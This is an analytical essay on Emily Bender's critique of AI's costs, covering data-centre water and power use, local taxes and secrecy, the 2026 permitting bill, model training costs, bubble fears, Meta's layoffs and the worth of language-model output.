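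Bender's critics have their strongest case on water. In Lawfare's *Scaling Laws All Things Data Centers with Andy Masley*, Masley disputes common claims about data centres' use of water and land, and their effect on electricity rates and local communities. He has calculated elsewhere that American data centres and the power plants that supply them accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. Most of that was for the ordinary internet. The data centres used only about 50 million gallons a day on site.

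Data centres can use a small share of a country's water and still use a large share of a town's. Hanna said in 2024 that Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, was using 29% of the town's water, which the public learned only after a year-long legal fight over the records. (On The Hot Dish in 2026, she remembered the figure as "something like half".) In the March episode, she read out a local news report that a Google site near Roanoke, Virginia, could draw two to eight million gallons a day from one reservoir. The higher figure is about a sixth of Masley's on-site total for the whole country, though some of the water a data centre draws is returned as wastewater. Masley's percentage is good evidence that AI isn't drying out America, but it doesn't address who will pay to expand Roanoke's water supply. People there wanted to know, and Bender thought they were asking the right questions.

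The podcast's regular news segment, "Fresh AI Hell", has many worse stories. Bender and Hanna's 2026 show notes include a data centre that drained 30 million gallons of water unnoticed, and a county with 37 data centres that asked its schools to save electricity. The segment's name suggests that it selects bad news, so its stories don't show what is typical.

Hanna described a hearing in Memphis at which residents confronted a representative of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over its data centre near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. The company had brought in gas turbines to power the data centre. This is much closer to what people usually mean by environmental racism than the Stochastic Parrots paper's example of the Maldives, because the people breathing the exhaust live near the turbines.

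Data centres can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Grids have large fixed costs, so a big new customer that pays its share leaves less for everyone else to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that growing demand had tended to lower average electricity prices in American states over the previous five years. North Dakota, where data centres had caused much of the growth, was among the states where inflation-adjusted prices fell. But when demand grows faster than supply, everyone pays more. This has happened in PJM, the power market that covers Pennsylvania and all or part of a dozen other states. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres were responsible for $9.3 billion of the cost of keeping enough power plants available in 2025–26.

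Heitkamp was more worried that a data centre might leave. Many rural Americans get their power from small cooperatives that they own. If a cooperative with 10,000 members borrows $100 million to serve a data centre that then closes, each member is left owing $10,000. Bender agreed that this was one of the "really real impacts", unlike the promises, which she compared to magic beans.

### Jobs, taxes and secrecy

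Bender said on The Hot Dish that there are no jobs once the construction workers leave, and that many of those workers come from elsewhere. If the state has also waived its sales tax, "you're getting absolutely nothing locally". This is too strong, since data centres do employ some people, and even a temporary job pays wages. Hanna noted that building unions don't mind short projects so long as another follows. But Bender's point about tax matters, because tax is the main thing a data centre has to offer a small town. Heitkamp thought a data centre ought to wipe out the rest of a county's property taxes, and complained that politicians were giving the money away. An Ohio state senator had told Hanna that Ohio ranked seventh for data centre construction but 27th for the tax it received, because it exempts construction from sales tax.

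The sums politicians announce can also mislead. At a summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, Senator Dave McCormick's office counted more than $90 billion of investment in Pennsylvania, including $25 billion from the investment firm Blackstone. Bender doubted that much of Blackstone's money would reach the state's economy. If it is spent on Nvidia chips, she said, "none of that's Pennsylvania".

All this makes a better case for bargaining hard than for refusing to build. But towns can't bargain well over a project they know little about. Companies often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not learn how much water or power a project will use, or even which company it is for. Joel Heitkamp, a former state senator and Heidi Heitkamp's brother and co-host, said cranes were up in Harwood, North Dakota, within three or four weeks of the announcement. Heidi Heitkamp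 uses AI all the time and thinks the country needs more data centres, but she objects to the secrecy as much as Bender does.

In Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), Robinson Meyer and Jael Holzman report that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. But in *Special Drop*, the polling firm Cygnal found that voters who live nearest to data centres are the most positive about them, and that support is falling among people with no experience of one. This complicates Bender's argument, but it may not mean that people come to like their data centre. Many existing data centres are much smaller than those that companies now want to build. Marx also described developers in northern Virginia buying out people who could no longer stand living next door, so some of the unhappiest neighbours have moved away.

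### The 2026 elections and the permitting bill

Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that by August 2026 opposition to data centres had transformed the midterm elections and led President Trump to defend the industry. After the vote, Bender and Hanna wrote in their notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) that voters had "widely rejected AI boosters and data center buildout", and complained that leading Democrats were responding by getting closer to the technology industry.

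Voters punished some politicians who had backed data centres. In Festus, Missouri, they had already removed council members who approved one. But Hanna knew of a woman in Ohio who led a successful campaign for a local moratorium and then apparently lost her primary. According to Heatmap News, many of the Democrats who won in November had promised to protect households from higher electricity bills. That promise concerns who pays for data centres and doesn't necessarily mean stopping them.

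The episode's title refers to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, which the notes describe as something "that nobody asked for". The bill sets new deadlines for federal decisions on energy and infrastructure projects, including power plants, power lines, pipelines and public transport (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy.

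Environmental groups disagreed about the bill. Earthjustice warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout", and more than 120 legal scholars signed a letter against it (Gumm, *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*, 2026). Two Oregon senators held up a vote over data centres on public land (Groetzinger, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, 2026). Evergreen Action, a climate group, denied in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that it was a pro-data-centre bill. Meyer and Holzman disagreed both with supporters who said it wouldn't help data centres and with opponents who called it an unqualified gift.

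The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, three days after Bender and Hanna recorded their episode. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported that Congress gave it final approval on 1 December and sent it to Trump. The bill is an awkward mixture for Bender, because faster permits will help companies build the data centres she opposes, but will also help anyone who wants to build clean power without data centres. The bill would also require utilities to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres, so outsiders would have to guess less.

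## The money: who can afford large models, who pays, and for what

In 2021 Bender's concern about money was that most researchers could not afford to take part. Bender and colleagues took their example from machine translation, where researchers compare programs by their BLEU score. It depends on how many of the short word sequences in a program's translation also appear in a translation by a person:

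BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. B is 1, or lower if the program's translation is shorter than the human one. If the four shares are 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, and B is 1, their product is 0.0576, the fourth root of that is 0.49, and the score is 49.

Strubell and colleagues estimated that Google's architecture search improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, for about $150,000 in computing. No reader would notice a difference that small. The example is a little unfair, though, because the search also produced a design that others could reuse. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le reported in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019) that the new design could match the older one's quality with 37.6% fewer parameters.

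Few universities could pay for such a search. Strubell's team calculated that buying the processors for their own, much smaller project would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of renting them. They urged governments to build shared computing centres for researchers, and Bender and her co-authors repeated the advice. In 2023 Bender discussed the trial of the National AI Research Resource. The task force that designed the resource proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, about what Meta plans to spend every week in 2026.

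The Stochastic Parrots paper also warned that chasing high scores could "direct resources away from" research into programs that understand language. This is hard to test, since nobody knows what the neglected research would have found.

### Dearer to build, cheaper to use

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, nearly 700 times the sum that Bender and her co-authors had found striking.

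The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to reverse the trend. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry's finances, said in WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* that DeepSeek had trained a competitive model for $5.5 million on 2,048 GPUs. The company spent much more than that in total, because the figure covers only the rental price of the chips for the final training run, about 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 each. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

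DeepSeek also let anyone download the model. A university can now study and adapt a model it could never afford to train, which partly answers the 2021 complaint. But the few companies that can pay for training still choose the text a model learns from and the languages it learns well.

### A business model for investors

By 2024 Bender was talking about investors' money. In *AGI Funny Business (Model)*, Bender and Hanna (2024) read the first press coverage of OpenAI with Brian Merchant, a journalist who had written a report on the industry's search for revenue. Bender said that OpenAI's beginning "hinged on the myth of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most of what people can. The idea was that this machine, once built, would work out how to make money. DAIR, the research institute where Hanna works, called this assurance "purely for the investors" in its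 summary of the episode.

Bender's joke fits 2019 better than OpenAI's founding. In 2019, Altman told an audience that OpenAI would ask its future machine how to earn a return. The articles in the episode date from December 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and Elon Musk, one of its founders, said it would have "no obligation to maximize profitability". By the time Bender made the joke, millions of people were paying for ChatGPT.

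*The AI Con* extends the criticism from OpenAI to the whole industry. The linguistics podcast Because Language introduced its interview with Bender and Hanna, in an episode titled *The A.I. Con*, by predicting a shakeout as more money poured in "with decreasing returns". On this account, companies need the hype because investors will keep paying only while they expect something much more valuable than a chatbot.

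### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for something than it will ever earn them, but it can still be useful, as railways were. One article for Bender and Hanna's June 2026 episode on the subject was headlined "AI Can Change The World And Still Be A Bubble". A crash would therefore not prove Bender right that the technology is overrated. The technology could also make large profits and still benefit only its owners.

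Many people closer to the industry's finances also expect trouble. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House technology official, said in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026) that he began his research without assuming there was a bubble and became convinced that companies were overinvesting, mainly in data centres. *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, points to investors, bond traders and insurers who are protecting themselves against a crash. This is weaker evidence than the article suggests, because people also protect themselves against events they don't expect.

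OpenAI's own figures show why investors are keen and why they might be nervous. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the first two columns of numbers in January 2026. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW | $10 billion |
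| 2025 | over $20 billion | 1.9 GW | about $10.5 billion |

The best argument for building more is that OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold in two years, and the company found customers for the extra capacity about as fast as it could add it. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. If it lasts five years, that is $10–12 billion a year, so the revenue would roughly pay for the building and chips and leave nothing for electricity, staff or research.

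The spending could still pay off if each gigawatt brought in more revenue. More efficient models can serve more customers with the same chips, and customers will pay more for an agent that finishes a day's work than for a chatbot that answers a question. But competitors could also become more efficient and cut their prices, and DeepSeek is a good reason to take that danger seriously. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* describes the stakes as vast wealth if investors are right and possibly a recession if they are wrong.

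In December 2024, Bender was waiting for the AI bubble "to finally pop". Two years later, companies were spending far more on AI. She may still be right, but an investor who had acted on her remark would have missed a long boom.

### Who would pay for a crash?

If the companies never earn their money back, their investors will have subsidised everyone who used the models cheaply. Many of those investors aren't rich. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites surveys in which 62% of Americans reported owning stocks, and about 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts.

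Lenders are increasingly exposed as well. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that big technology companies had for years paid for AI infrastructure out of revenue, but that the industry now relied more on "complex and opaque financial instruments". For example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture building Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Meta rents the site, an arrangement that keeps most of the debt out of its accounts.

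Bender and Hanna's guest in June was Matt Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies. In the institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, he argues that a campaign for a bailout has begun "in a quiet and veiled form", and that executives sound like people who suspect their industry will need rescuing. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he also complains that even politicians who criticise AI assume it will transform society. In their notes to the episode, Bender and Hanna take his side on policy and promise to explain how to "push back against arguments for a government bailout".

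A direct payment to technology companies would be very unpopular, but Ramzanali worries more about less visible help. In Tech Policy Press' *What to Do if the AI Bubble Bursts*, he recalls the backlash when OpenAI's finance chief mentioned loan guarantees, and notes that states already give data centres billions of dollars in tax breaks. Government support matters to Bender's argument because it would pass the losses to taxpayers who never chose to invest.

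### Meta's layoffs

Bender thinks spending on large models is already hurting employees. In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and stopped hiring for about 6,000 open jobs. Its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, wrote in a memo that the aim was to run the company more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". Twenty-six of the laid-off employees sued, alleging that Meta had used AI tools to choose whom to lay off and had penalised people for taking medical or family leave. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions.

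According to the lawsuit, Meta plans to spend $125–145 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, so only the top of that range is double. When Bender and Hanna discussed the case in August, Bender said Meta did not really think it could automate these people's work. She said it had decided to "put all of this capital into data centers" and was cutting jobs to help pay for them.

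Gale's memo supports this reading, and so do Meta's accounts. Meta generated about $116 billion in cash in 2025, less than the bottom of the range for 2026. The layoffs can fill only a little of the gap. If each of the 14,000 jobs would have cost $400,000 a year, Meta saves $5.6 billion a year, or about 4% of $135 billion. The effect on profit is larger, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its working life. Spread over six years, $135 billion is $22.5 billion a year, and the saving covers about a quarter of that.

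Bender may still be wrong about what Meta's managers believed. According to the headline of one of the articles for Bender and Hanna's October episode, Mark Zuckerberg's "bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI" had imploded. If so, Meta did expect to automate some of the work and was mistaken.

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, made the opposite claim from Gale's when it cut about 4,000 jobs, 40% of its workforce. Dorsey and his co-author wrote that AI could take over the coordinating that managers do. Bender said that companies make such claims to raise their share price and that "it's never true". "Never" is too strong, because how much work AI can do varies by job and has changed quickly.

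### What is the output worth?

Bender's view of the costs depends largely on her belief that language models produce little of value. If they only make imitation text, almost any price is too high. She calls them "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists them as one kind of "synthetic media generating machines" and separates them from systems that predict the shapes of proteins or play Go.

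Bender regards lumping different AI technologies together as part of the marketing, and she is right to keep them apart. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model now predicts storms three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. An extra day to evacuate is very valuable. But the hurricane model is not a chatbot, so its success can't justify what companies spend on chatbots.

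Results in mathematics are much harder for Bender to set aside, because language models produced them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Bender's response to such results has been about credit. In August she discussed ten earlier results from OpenAI, and a Scientific American article in which mathematicians accused the company of combining other people's recent work without citing it. She recommended the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians set out how research in their field should work. She already held this standard in 2024, when she said that a world-class researcher is someone with "good citational practice".

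The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) describe OpenAI as "trying to take credit" for the work of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. If he is right, OpenAI owes him credit, and its agents did less of the thinking than the company suggests. The proof is still correct. In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a stronger result with a lot of help from AI, so Buckmaster, whose credit Bender defends, evidently finds AI useful.

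A computer can check a proof, which removes the usual worry that a language model has written something plausible but false. Programs can be partly checked in the same way, but the evidence on software is more favourable to Bender. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This fits Bender's criticism in August that managers at Block were confusing the documents and code people produce with the work itself. A 30% increase in releases is still considerable, however.

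### When the benefits go to someone else

Even when the output is useful, the people who bear its cost may gain little from it. The notes to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) quote a report on a study of 25,000 workers. Those who used AI saved 3% of their time and received only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain as pay. For someone earning $50,000, 3% is worth $1,500 a year, and the worker would get between $45 and $105 of it. The study predates the agents of 2026, so the time saved may now be much larger, but employers could still keep most of the gain.

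Economists have two tests for judging a case like this. Under the stricter one, a change is an improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off. Under the looser one, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Suppose a new model is worth $50 billion to its owners and users and costs people who get nothing from it $10 billion. It easily passes the looser test, but it fails the stricter one unless somebody pays those people the $10 billion.

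In 2021 Bender complained that the costs and benefits of large language models go to different people. That complaint holds however large the benefits are, but their size changes the remedy. If a model's output is nearly worthless, there is nothing to compensate anyone with, and the sensible course is not to build it. If the output is worth a great deal, those who benefit can afford to pay for the damage through taxes, higher wages or better terms for the towns that host data centres, and refusing to build the model would forgo that money. But no payment could make up for some losses, such as a flooded island.
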